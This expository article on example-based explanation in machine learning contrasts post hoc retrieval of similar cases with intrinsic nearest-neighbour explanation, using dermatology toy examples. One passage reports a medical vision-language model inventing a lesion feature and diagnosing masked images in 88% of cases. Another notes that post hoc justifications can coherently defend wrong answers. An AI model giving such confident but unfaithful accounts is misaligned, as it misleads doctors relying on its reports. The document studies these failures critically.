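# Post hoc explanation by retrieved examples, and how it differs from intrinsic explanation

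## Classifiers, embeddings and explanation by example

Explanation by example accounts for a model's prediction by showing other cases beside it, usually from the model's training data. In dermatology, a typical setting, a doctor photographs a mole and gives the picture to a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here "malignant" and "benign". The classifier returns "malignant", and beside that answer the screen shows three earlier lesions under the heading "similar cases", each with a confirmed diagnosis of melanoma.

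Researchers have built similar displays. In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (2023), Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues showed nine doctors at University Hospital Zurich the six closest labelled lesions beside the one they had to diagnose. The system in *Composed Vision-Language Retrieval for Skin Cancer Case Search* (2026) takes a photograph and clinical text and returns the five most similar cases.

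The doctor will probably take the three melanomas as the reason for the answer. The display does not show whether the classifier used these cases when it computed its answer, or whether it would have answered differently without them. The most common kind of neural classifier does not use the retrieved cases to compute its answer.

### The parts of a classifier

Training data are inputs paired with correct labels. For *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features* (2018), Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues used three collections of magnified skin photographs, ranging from 888 to 16,691 images. They started with ResNet-50, a standard image network that had already learnt general shapes and colours from over a million everyday pictures, and trained it further on the lesion photographs. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers,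 called weights, little by little until its outputs fit the labels well. The weights then stay fixed, and the network can classify a new photograph even if the training images have been deleted.

The network has two parts. The encoder, $f$, turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers called the embedding, which has 2,048 entries in the network that Tschandl and colleagues used. The head, $h$, is usually a single linear layer that turns the embedding into one score per class. The classifier is $h(f(x))$, and it predicts the class with the highest score. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) uses the same letters for networks that add a comparison with stored examples between the encoder and the head.

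A toy version with two numbers in place of 2,048 makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose the encoder turns the new lesion into $f(x) = (1, 3)$, and training has produced this head:

$$\text{malignant score} = 0.5\,z_1 + 1.5\,z_2, \qquad \text{benign score} = 3,$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two entries of the embedding. The malignant score is $0.5 + 4.5 = 5$, which beats 3. To get probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax function, which raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total. Here that gives $e^5 / (e^5 + e^3) \approx 0.88$ for "malignant". No earlier lesion enters the sum. The training cases helped to fix the constants 0.5, 1.5 and 3, but the head does not look any of them up.

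An embedding is also a point in space, so two lesions can lie near each other or far apart. Because the encoder was trained to separate the diagnoses, lesions with the same diagnosis tend to lie closer together, though the tendency can be weak. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Tschandl and colleagues found an average of 0.667 between lesions with the same diagnosis and 0.601 between lesions with different ones. These averages cover whole collections, whereas a display shows only the few closest cases.

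### The k-nearest-neighbour rule

Some classifiers do consult earlier cases. The oldest and simplest is the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges described in 1951. It has no head and needs no training beyond storing the labelled cases. Given a new case, it proceeds in three steps:

1. Measure the distance from the new case to every stored case.
2. Keep the $k$ closest, where $k$ is a small number chosen in advance.
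3. Return the class that most of those $k$ cases carry.

Suppose the archive holds five lesions, placed in the same toy space as the new one at (1, 3):

| Stored lesion | Embedding | Diagnosis | Distance from (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 4) | malignant | 1.00 |
| B | (2, 4) | malignant | 1.41 |
| C | (1, 1) | benign | 2.00 |
| D | (1, 0) | benign | 3.00 |
| E | (4, 0) | benign | 4.24 |

With $k = 3$, the neighbours are A, B and C, and "malignant" wins by two votes to one. With $k = 5$, all five lesions vote and "benign" wins by three to two. *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) describes several refinements, including a common one that weights each vote by one divided by the neighbour's distance. The weighted votes add up to about 1.71 for "malignant" and 1.07 for "benign", so the answer changes back to "malignant".

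Which example counts as most similar also depends on the distance measure someone chose. Cunningham and Delany ask whether (5, 1) or (4, 4) is nearer to (1, 1). Straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between coordinates, and by that measure (5, 1) is nearer, at 4 against 4.24. Cubing the differences and taking the cube root of their sum instead makes (4, 4) nearer, at 3.78 against 4.

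A simple rule that copies the label of the nearest stored case can classify well. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Cover (1982) recalls the result he and Peter Hart published in 1967 that, with an unlimited supply of stored cases, this rule errs at most twice as often as the best possible rule. If the best possible rule errs on 5% of cases, the nearest-neighbour rule errs on no more than 10%.

For this classifier, both of the doctor's questions have definite answers. It did use the cases it shows, since their votes are the prediction. Anyone can also check what it would have predicted without one of them. If lesion A is deleted, the three nearest cases become B, C and D, which vote "benign" by two to one. Deleting A from the archive of the classifier with a head leaves the scores at 5 and 3. The head might have been different if A had been missing during training, but finding out exactly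 would require retraining it. An explanation by example is intrinsic when the cases shown take part in the computation, and post hoc when a separate procedure looks them up for display.

The two kinds of classifier are easy to confuse because they can share an encoder. Tschandl and colleagues calculated probabilities from the nearest training lesions in the embedding space of their trained network, so that four melanomas among five neighbours gave a melanoma probability of 0.8. They compared this method with the network's classification head by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. With 16 neighbours, the neighbour method scored 0.842, 0.806 and 0.852 on the three collections, and the head scored 0.830, 0.810 and 0.847. A doctor who sees the head's answer beside the neighbours is looking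 at the output of two procedures, which can give different answers for the same patient even though their overall performance is similar.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that people often confuse when they call an explanation good. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person.

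The toy classifier can show each without the other. Suppose the first number in its embedding rises with uneven pigment and the second with the presence of a ruler in the photograph. Doctors in the clinic lay rulers beside lesions that worry them, so rulers were correlated with melanoma in the training data. Pigment contributes 0.5 to the malignant score of 5, and the ruler contributes 4.5. If the same lesion is photographed without the ruler, the embedding becomes (1, 0), the malignant score drops to 0.5, and the classifier answers "benign". Most dermatologists would be satisfied with a caption that gives uneven pigment as the reason, but it would be almost wholly unfaithful. A caption citing the ruler would be faithful, though no dermatologist would accept a ruler as a ground for diagnosing cancer.

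A retrieved photograph does not indicate what it has in common with the new case. Lesions A and B lie close to the new lesion mainly because their photographs also contain rulers, but a doctor who sees them may well notice the pigment instead and draw the wrong conclusion, even if the neighbours were correctly chosen. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, describe the same problem with two objects that are both red and round, where a person may think the model responded to the colour when it responded to the shape.

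Some current medical models also give plausible but unfaithful explanations. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) covers MedGemma, which takes images and answers in text. Shown a photograph of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, MedGemma diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and described a "pearly or waxy" lesion that was not in the picture. The researchers then masked the lesion in 200 images, so the right response was to decline to diagnose. In 88% of cases the model gave a diagnosis anyway, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma. The model's wording would fit a real case of that cancer, but it can hardly describe what the model found in an image where the lesion is hidden.

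Jacovi and Goldberg think such explanations may be the worst kind for high-stakes decisions. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Asking the judge whether the explanation looks right would not help, because human judgement measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. They argue that people cannot certify faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

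Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the model's supposed reasons, choosing random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model's answer when punctuation was highlighted, and would make better decisions, though the highlighting reveals nothing about how the model works. Because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, they propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

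### Why people ask for examples

Examples appeal to people despite these difficulties, partly because people are used to reasoning from them. A lawyer cites an earlier judgment whose facts resemble the client's, and Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that doctors refer to case studies to support a planned treatment. Poché and colleagues add that people use examples in everyday life both to understand things and to argue for them. They also cite user studies in which people found similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation, which is evidence about plausibility.

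A doctor can also inspect a case, such as a photograph of a real patient with a biopsy result, but can't interpret a list of 2,048 numbers. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) argue in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* that users who distrust an opaque model may doubt an abstract rule but will rarely doubt that an earlier case happened. The explanation also keeps the same simple form however complicated the model becomes. The usual alternative at the time was to train a readable set of rules or a decision tree to imitate the opaque model, but making the imitation more readable tended to make it less accurate. In one experiment the paper cites, the imitation kept only 60% of the improvement gained by combining many models.

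Tschandl and colleagues give a more practical reason. A classifier trained on three diagnoses must assign one of them to every lesion, including kinds of lesion that were not in its training data, and the probability alone doesn't show when this has happened. If the retrieved cases look nothing like the patient's lesion, the doctor can see that and disregard the answer.

Retrieved cases can be useful without being faithful. Lipton notes that a diagnostic model can inform a doctor by pointing to similar cases even when it doesn't reveal its inner workings, and Gassner and colleagues compare retrieval to an automated literature search. On that view, the three melanomas on the screen are useful as reference material. The risk is that the doctor will count them as independent support for the classifier's answer, even though they come from the same encoder. In the toy example, the ruler raised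 the malignant score and also brought lesions A and B to the top of the list, so the same error produced both the answer and the cases that seemed to confirm it.

*DermAgent* (2026), a dermatology system, retrieves past cases, each with a disease label and a clinical description, as evidence for its answers. Its developers stress that the model cannot fabricate such evidence from its weights alone. That is true of the cases, but how the model gets from them to its answer still needs checking.

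Real cases can also fail to explain anything to the user. Nugent and Cunningham warn that the similarity measure may contain expert knowledge that a novice lacks, so the novice cannot tell why the retrieved case is relevant. The later *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham and Nugent, 2009) concludes that supplying only the nearest neighbour is not enough. It selects cases for their usefulness as explanations and adds information on how the differences between the cases affect the prediction. Their earlier paper gives one reason why that information matters. A feature that the new case shares with its neighbour may count against the predicted class, but a user who sees only the two cases is likely to assume that it supports that class.

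## What makes an explanation post hoc or intrinsic

Researchers use the words "intrinsic" and "post hoc" for three different distinctions. The first is dependence, which is whether the model uses the cases on the doctor's screen to compute its answer. The second is timing, which is whether someone produced the explanation after training had finished. The third is design, which is whether the developers constrained the model so that people could explain it. The three usually go together, which is probably why few papers separate them. When they don't, dependence determines what an explanation can guarantee.

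### Transparency and post hoc explanation

In 2016, Lipton divided ways of understanding a model into two groups. Transparency addresses the question "How does the model work?", and post hoc explanation addresses "What else can the model tell me?" Much of the later literature starts from this division.

Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The toy head from the dermatology example, with two multiplications and one sum, easily qualifies. A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can state. In a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, one question might be whether the patient's diastolic blood pressure exceeds 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure,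 for instance whether mathematicians can prove that it always reaches the same solution, as they can for linear models but not for deep neural networks.

A model can have one of these properties and lack another. To perform as well as a deep network, a linear model often needs inputs transformed so heavily that nobody can say what each one means. Its training is still well understood, but it is no longer decomposable. Even weights with an obvious meaning can mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

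In *Greybox XAI*, Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues (2022) redefine algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to follow the process that leads from input to output. They list six types of model that always have it, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, decision trees and linear models. The nearest-neighbour classifier is an odd case under Lipton's definition, because it has almost no training procedure to prove anything about.

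Lipton classes verbal explanations, visualisations and explanation by example as post hoc. Explanation by example, as he uses the term, means finding a case's nearest neighbours in the hidden layers of a trained network. He thinks people are interpretable only in the post hoc sense, because the way someone makes a decision may differ from the way they explain it. Post hoc methods let developers explain an opaque model without giving up any of its accuracy.

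He warns that the division is not absolute. Some post hoc techniques try to uncover what a model's parameters do, which he lists as an aim of transparency. Explanation by example can also be either post hoc or intrinsic. For a network with a head, a list of neighbours is extra information for the doctor, whereas a nearest-neighbour classifier uses the same list to make its prediction.

### The two camps

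*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes the intrinsic and post hoc approaches as paradigms with incompatible beliefs. The intrinsic camp holds that people can explain a model only if its developers designed it to be explained, and that such models can perform as well as opaque ones. Cynthia Rudin, its best-known advocate, argues against relying on post hoc explanations in high-stakes decisions. The post hoc camp holds that people can also explain opaque models, although doing so may be very difficult, and that models built without regard to explanation will be useful for more tasks.

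Part of the disagreement is about what companies can do. Most adopt an existing general-purpose model and think about explanation later, and few have the expertise to build a specialized one, so post hoc methods are the only kind available to them. Advocates of intrinsic explanation reply that these companies are being short-sighted, and that researchers should not let industry's habits determine the direction of their work.

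Madsen and colleagues think that neither post hoc nor intrinsic methods have succeeded. One of their examples against post hoc methods is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal numbers. High accuracy seemed to show that the network had learnt grammar, but other researchers later obtained equally high accuracy from untrained networks.

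Critics of intrinsic explanation argue that developers usually constrain only part of the model. The standard example is attention, a component that computes a weighted sum of intermediate results, one for each word. Many researchers read the weights as the importance of the words. The weights are part of the computation, but in older language networks an opaque layer mixed information between positions before attention was applied. A large weight at the fourth position therefore does not establish that the fourth word mattered.

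Some newer methods are neither post hoc nor intrinsic. In one approach the paper describes, developers train a model so that an outside explanation method becomes faithful to it. The explanation comes from a separate procedure, as in post hoc methods, but the developers planned for it during training.

### Timing, design and dependence

"Post hoc" literally refers to timing. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, place model-based interpretability in the modelling stage of a project and post hoc interpretability in the analysis that follows. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, separate methods that people can apply retroactively from those they must plan in advance, and note that the terminology is not standardised. A court or a bank regulator may want an explanation of a model already in service, and a retroactive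 method can provide one without affecting the model's performance.

Timing alone doesn't distinguish post hoc from intrinsic explanations, though. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds a new patient's neighbours after its archive has been filled, so its explanation also literally comes after training. The explanation is still intrinsic, because the prediction is based entirely on those neighbours.

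Design is now the more common criterion. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines intrinsic interpretability by how the model is built and post hoc interpretability by the use of analysis techniques on an existing model. However, design reflects what the developers intended, which can differ from how the model produces its output. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the neighbours determine the answer even if nobody constrained the model for the sake of explanation. Developers can also build a model to be explained and still attach displays that its output doesn't depend on.

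The labels "intrinsic" and "post hoc" apply to particular explanations, and only loosely to models. Steerling-8B, a language model designed throughout for explanation, offers both kinds. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained it so that users could trace any output to words in the input, named concepts and training data. The explanation by concepts is intrinsic because the score of each possible next word is a sum of contributions from the concepts plus a remainder. To explain an output by training data, the system retrieves the documents whose embeddings most resemble the output's. This explanation is post hoc because the output does not depend on the retrieved documents, and the developers state that the match shows similarity, not causation.

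In their 2023 survey of example-based methods, Poché and colleagues use "intrinsic" in yet another sense, for methods that developers must plan for during training but that leave the finished model unchanged. They call models that are explainable by construction "by design". One intrinsic method in their sense estimates which training cases shaped a prediction by replaying the training from copies of the weights that the developers saved along the way. The finished model would give the same predictions if nobody had saved the copies, so this explanation is post hoc by the criterion of dependence. The word "prototype" doesn't show whether an explanation is post hoc or intrinsic either, because the survey covers both prototypes that researchers pick out afterwards to explain a trained model and prototypes that a network uses to classify.

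Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, come closest to using dependence as the dividing line. Under their criterion of causal necessity, a method is intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the path of computation, so that modifying them directly alters the output. The same idea appears in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017), which describes its explanations as "loyal to what the network actually computes". *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) calls the two kinds "introspective" explanation and "post-hoc rationalisation". It argues that it is vital for engineers to know which kind they have when correcting a fault, predicting how a critical system will behave or establishing who is accountable, because a rationalisation may fit the behaviour seen so far but have little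 to do with the underlying decision.

A little notation shows where the guarantee comes from. Write $e(x)$ for the explanation of input $x$ and $\hat{y}$ for the prediction. In the intrinsic case a fixed rule $g$ computes the prediction from the explanation and nothing else:

$$\hat{y} = g(e(x)).$$

In the post hoc case the head $h$ computes the prediction from the embedding $f(x)$, while a separate retrieval procedure $r$ uses the same embedding to search the archive $D$:

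$$\hat{y} = h(f(x)), \qquad e(x) = r(f(x), D).$$

In the intrinsic case, two inputs with the same explanation must receive the same prediction, because the explanation is $g$'s only input. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, call this property consistency. The post hoc formulas do not imply it. Suppose the screen in the toy example shows only the nearest case. A lesion at (1, 2) gets a malignant score of 3.5, above the benign score of 3, so it is classified as malignant. A lesion at (1, 1.5) gets a malignant score of only 2.75, so it is classified as benign. Lesion C is the nearest stored case to both, so the doctor sees the same benign case beside two opposite predictions. A nearest-neighbour classifier with $k = 1$ would have to call both lesions benign.

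An intrinsic explanation is consistent because of how the model computes its answer. A post hoc explanation may also be consistent for a particular model, but that has to be shown separately.

### The deletion test

A simple way to check whether a model's predictions depend on the component that produces the explanation is to delete that component, along with any stored cases it draws on, without retraining the model or changing anything else. The explanation is post hoc if the predictions stay the same, and intrinsic if the model can no longer make predictions.

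Some models fall in between, such as the hybrids Gao and colleagues describe, which compute their output from both named concepts and a side channel of unnamed numbers. The side channel helps accuracy, and they classify these hybrids as intrinsic designs that give up some fidelity. Suppose such a model names one concept, uneven pigment, which contributes 0.5 to a malignant score of 5, and the other 4.5 comes through the side channel. Deleting the concept leaves 4.5, still above the benign score of 3, so the answer stays the same. The concept contributed to the score, but only a tenth of it. For this reason, the developers of Steerling-8B require a model to report the share of each prediction that its concepts do not account for.

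The table applies the test to five cases in which the usual labels give uncertain or misleading results.

| What the model shows | What to delete | Predictions afterwards | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nearest-neighbour classifier shows its neighbours | The archive and the search | None | Intrinsic |
| A decision tree shows the training cases in its leaf | The stored cases | Unchanged | Post hoc |
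| A linear model shows thousands of weighted inputs | The weighted inputs | None | Intrinsic |
| A network with a head shows neighbours in its embedding | The archive and the search | Unchanged | Post hoc |
| A language model writes a justification after answering | The text after the answer | Unchanged | Post hoc |

The nearest-neighbour classifier is the clearest of these, provided the screen shows every case that voted. With $k = 5$, the vote in the toy archive is "benign", although the two nearest lesions, A and B, are malignant. A screen with room for only two cases would show these two melanomas beside the answer "benign", even though both voted against it.

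In a decision tree, each series of answers ends at a leaf, which holds a prediction. Suppose ten training lesions reached a certain leaf and nine were melanomas, so training stored a melanoma probability of 0.9 there. After training, the tree predicts from the stored number without using the lesions, so a display of the ten lesions is a post hoc explanation, even though it matches the prediction exactly. If the clinic later corrects two of the nine diagnoses to benign, the display will show seven melanomas out of ten, but the tree will still predict 0.9. The series of questions that led to the leaf is an intrinsic explanation of the same prediction.

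A linear model with thousands of inputs meets the test for an intrinsic explanation, since its weighted inputs are the entire computation. But hardly anyone could read them all, and Lipton concludes that neither linear models nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, because a large enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A shorter list can leave out the inputs that change the answer. Suppose a model has 10,000 inputs and answers "malignant" when their contributions add up to more than zero, and "benign" otherwise. The user sees only the five largest contributions, which total +2. If each of the other 9,995 contributes −0.0003, they total about −3, and the model answers "benign" even though the five contributions shown favor "malignant".

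An explanation that shows neighbours from the network's own embedding is post hoc, because the network does not compare the input with stored cases to make its prediction. The toy classifier's scores, for example, stay the same without the archive. Such an explanation is easy to mistake for an intrinsic one because the embedding is part of the computation. It would become intrinsic only if the developers replaced the network's head with a vote among the neighbours.

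A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece can depend only on what came before. A justification that follows the answer therefore can't have contributed to it. But *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for an explanation may influence the answer, so a fair test keeps the request and cuts off only the text after the answer.

If the model writes its explanation first, the answer can depend on it, though this may make the answer worse. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) compares the two orders in models that predict disease from patient records. The explanations used for training came from a procedure that already had the correct diagnosis. Models that learnt to write the explanation first had to produce one for each new patient without knowing the diagnosis, and then base the diagnosis on text that could be wrong.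 Their performance fell, but it recovered when the same explanations came after the diagnosis.

### What the distinction does not settle

The result of the deletion test gives little indication of whether an explanation will help anyone. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for comparing explanation methods, treats terms such as "post-hoc interpretability" as names for capacities and leaves fidelity and user benefit to be evaluated separately.

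An intrinsic explanation can be useless even when it is very short. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that classify graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) joined by lines. An extractor selects a small part of the graph as the explanation, and a classifier computes the prediction from that part alone. In the paper's example, every graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node, and the correct label is "positive" if blue nodes outnumber red ones. A network can classify every graph correctly if the extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node for "positive" and the green one for "negative". The classifier predicts the label from that node's colour, and the explanation leaves out the red and blue nodes that determine the label.

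This network passes the deletion test for an intrinsic explanation, because without the extractor it has nothing to classify. Its explanations are also consistent, since green always goes with "negative". But they make green and violet nodes look important, although both colors occur in every graph, and they omit the count that determined the answer. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published designs can achieve the best possible performance with such explanations, and find that they also arise in ordinary training.

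The same thing happens with text. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) describes a network that selects a sentence from a document and classifies the document from that sentence. In most cases, the selector ended up encoding the class in the sentence's position, choosing the first sentence for one class and any other sentence for the other class.

A post hoc explanation can be accurate and informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it makes the model's answers to similar questions easier to predict. In its test, an observer sees a language model's answer to a question and predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered version. Observers predicted better when they also saw the model's own explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* considers such explanations unlikely to come from genuine introspection and warns that they can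 coherently justify a wrong answer. Both claims can be true, because a text may carry information about a model's behaviour without recording the steps behind a particular answer.

Post hoc explanations can even come with a proof that they are sufficient. Weinbauer and colleagues study when part of an input can be a sufficient explanation, meaning that every input containing that part receives the same prediction. The green node is an intrinsic explanation but is not sufficient, because it also occurs in every positive graph.

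Weinbauer and colleagues prove that a method can supply sufficient explanations for every input if and only if no input is contained in another with a different label. For example, if "great" is a positive review and "not great" a negative one, any part of the first also occurs in the second, so no part of the first can guarantee "positive". Such pairs are common in data of varying size. In MUTAG, a collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, 14% of the molecules are contained in one with the opposite label. Nine of the ten collections of texts, proteins and other molecules that the researchers examined had at least one such pair, which rules out a fully sufficient method for any classifier that fits the labels. Photographs of a fixed size always have a sufficient explanation, because no complete photograph is part of another, though in the worst case the explanation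 is the whole photograph.

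## Retrieving the training cases that a trained classifier treats as similar

A network with a classification head makes its predictions without using stored cases, but developers can still use it to measure how alike two cases are. They compare the numbers it computes for a new case with those it computes for each training case, then show the user the closest training cases. Researchers in medical computing were already taking similarity measures from diagnostic models in the early 1990s.

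### From gynaecology to deep networks

For *The Formal Design and Evaluation of a Variety of Medical Diagnostic Programs*, Todd and Stamper (1993) collected 1,270 past cases of abdominal pain of suspected gynaecological origin and used them to compare diagnostic programs. The usual program at the time was "independence Bayes". For each possible diagnosis, it multiplies how common the diagnosis is by the probability of each of the patient's findings under that diagnosis, assuming that the findings are unrelated once the diagnosis is known. *The Relative Accuracy of a Variety of Medical Diagnostic Programs*, which draws on a database of the same size, reports that programs allowing for interactions between findings were not significantly more accurate.

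A nearest-neighbour program shows the doctor real patient records, but it was often much less accurate than independence Bayes, which gives only a probability. Stamper, Todd and Macpherson (1994), in *Case-Based Explanation for Medical Diagnostic Programs, with an Example from Gynaecology*, combined the two by using Bayes' theorem to define the distance between patients. The simpler alternative was Hamming distance, which counts the findings on which two patients differ. If one earlier patient differs from the new one only in the result of a pregnancy test, and another only in having a headache, Hamming distance puts both at 1. A distance based on the Bayesian program can put the first patient further away, because a pregnancy test changes the probability of an ectopic pregnancy far more than a headache does.

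The new distance matched clinicians' idea of similarity as well as Hamming distance did, and it raised the accuracy of nearest-neighbour diagnosis to that of the Bayesian program. *The Relative Accuracy* recommends the nearest-neighbour method for clinical use because it is equally accurate and more accountable. When the neighbours supply the diagnosis, the explanation is intrinsic, even though the distances come from another model. Later researchers mostly kept the other model's prediction and used the neighbours only to explain it, which makes the explanation post hoc.

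Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, used the trained neural network or decision tree itself as the distance measure over the training set. With a tree, the natural choice is to count two cases as similar if they end at the same leaf. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, describe the version for networks, in which the network predicted whether a patient with pneumonia would die. To explain a prediction, the method compared the outputs of the network's hidden layer, which lies between input and prediction, and retrieved the training patients whose outputs were closest in straight-line distance to those of the patient in question. The 1999 paper gave no detailed results and did not test the method on users, but it is the paper that reviews of deep learning usually cite for case-based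 explanation.

In 2016 Lipton restated the method for deep networks and credited it to Caruana and colleagues. He also cited earlier language research in which Mikolov and colleagues examined a network's word representations by listing each word's nearest neighbours. In Lipton's example, a model classifies a tumour as malignant, and the explanation consists of other tumours that the model treats as very similar.

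### The procedure

Neighbour retrieval for a modern classifier takes five steps:

1. Freeze the encoder $f$, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run every training case $x_i$ through the encoder and store its embedding $z_i = f(x_i)$ together with its label.
3. Run the new case $x$ through the same encoder to get $z = f(x)$.
4. Compute the distance $d_i = \lVert z - z_i \rVert$ from the new case to every stored embedding.
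5. Sort the training cases by distance and show the $k$ closest with their labels.

Developers carry out the first two steps once, but must repeat them if they retrain the network, because new weights move every case to a different place.

Retrieval needs modest computing resources for a medical archive. The largest collection that Tschandl and colleagues used has 16,691 photographs. At 2,048 numbers per photograph, the stored embeddings contain about 34 million numbers, which take up 137 megabytes at four bytes each. Poché and colleagues warn that computing every distance becomes impractical for much larger training sets, though faster search techniques exist.

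A new toy example shows what the doctor sees. The embedding again has two numbers, but this head uses only the first and outputs "malignant" when that number exceeds 1.9. The new lesion, called the query, has the embedding (2.0, 1.0).

| Training case | Embedding | Label | Distance from (2.0, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.8, 1.0) | benign | 0.20 |
| B | (1.7, 1.2) | benign | 0.36 |
| C | (2.6, 1.4) | malignant | 0.72 |
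| D | (3.0, 0.5) | malignant | 1.12 |
| E | (0.5, 0.5) | benign | 1.58 |

The head classifies the query as malignant, since 2.0 is more than 1.9. With $k = 3$ the screen shows A, B and C, so the doctor reads "malignant" above two benign lesions and one malignant one. The computation is correct, and the head classifies all five training cases correctly. The mismatch arises because the query lies just above the threshold, A and B lie just below it, and the distance between two embeddings does not depend on which side of the threshold they fall.

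### What each choice changes

A developer could instead search on the raw inputs, such as the pixels of the photographs. This search does not use the model, and Poché and colleagues cite work by Hanawa and colleagues suggesting that it gives users information about the data rather than the model. A search on the head's final score would count a lesion at (2.0, 9.0) as identical to the query, because the score does not depend on the second number, although the encoder places the two far apart. Most methods search on the embedding, which is the output of the last hidden layer. The embedding reflects what the network has learnt about the classes and still preserves differences between cases with the same score. Some of those differences have no effect on the prediction, a problem that contribution weighting addresses.

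The distance measure can change which case comes first. Several researchers who searched the embeddings of image networks used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings from the origin and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(z, z_i) = \frac{z \cdot z_i}{\lVert z \rVert \, \lVert z_i \rVert}.$$

For the query, C scores 0.9995 and A scores 0.9991, so C moves from third place to first. A screen with room for one case would now show a malignant lesion instead of the benign one it would show using straight-line distance. The network and its prediction stay the same.

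The retrieved cases also depend on which cases the search can draw from. If the hospital's archive lacked A and B, the three nearest cases would be C, D and E, and most of the cases shown would be malignant. Developers usually search the whole training set, but they may leave out cases without a confirmed diagnosis, or be unable to show some patients' photographs. The search always returns $k$ cases, however far away they are, and Poché and colleagues note that where training data are sparse, the retrieved cases may be too distant to be relevant. If the doctor knows what a typical distance is, printing the distances beside the pictures would at least show when even the nearest case is far away.

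Changing $k$ can change a nearest-neighbour classifier's answer, but here it changes only the impression the retrieved cases give. For this query, the nearest lesion is benign, the nearest three are two benign and one malignant, the nearest four are evenly split, and the nearest five are three benign and two malignant. No value of $k$ produces a malignant majority.

Developers can avoid the apparent contradiction by showing only cases that the network assigns to the same class as the query. Poché and colleagues consider this important because similar examples are supposed to make the user more comfortable with the model's decision, and an example that the model classifies differently is confusing. With this filter, the screen shows C and D, both malignant, but the doctor no longer sees that two benign lesions lie nearer than either of them, which is a useful hint that the case is borderline.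 A display could instead show the nearest case from each predicted class with its distance, here A at 0.20 and C at 0.72. Researchers in case-based reasoning have long called the closest case with a different class the nearest unlike neighbour.

The closest case is not always the most persuasive either. Keane and Kenny describe later work by a group in Dublin that had tested its methods on predicting whether drinkers were over the legal alcohol limit. The group proposed showing an *a fortiori* case, which has the same class as the query but lies nearer to the decision boundary. If someone who drank less was over the limit, then a similar person who drank more probably is too. In the toy archive, a malignant lesion whose first number was 1.95 would be an *a fortiori* case for the query, but the archive has no such lesion. This is a practical weakness of the approach, which needs a case in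 the narrow strip between the query and the boundary.

### Weighting the search by what counts for the prediction

Straight-line distance weights both numbers in the embedding equally, but the toy head uses only the first. Real heads also use entries unequally, though to a lesser degree, and an entry that matters a great deal for one diagnosis may hardly matter for another. A search can account for this by multiplying each difference by a weight that reflects how much the network relies on that entry.

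Shin, Park and colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology began testing such weights in 1999, the same year as Caruana and colleagues and apparently without knowing of their work. They applied the weights to the inputs of small networks, first on data about semiconductor production and later on standard test sets. In their "sensitivity" method, the developer sets one feature to zero, records how much the network's output changes, and averages the absolute change over the training set. In the toy embedding, with the first number minus 1.9 as the output, this gives the first feature a weight of 1.92 and the second a weight of zero. Sensitivity was one of the two best of the four methods they compared, though the order varied between data sets.

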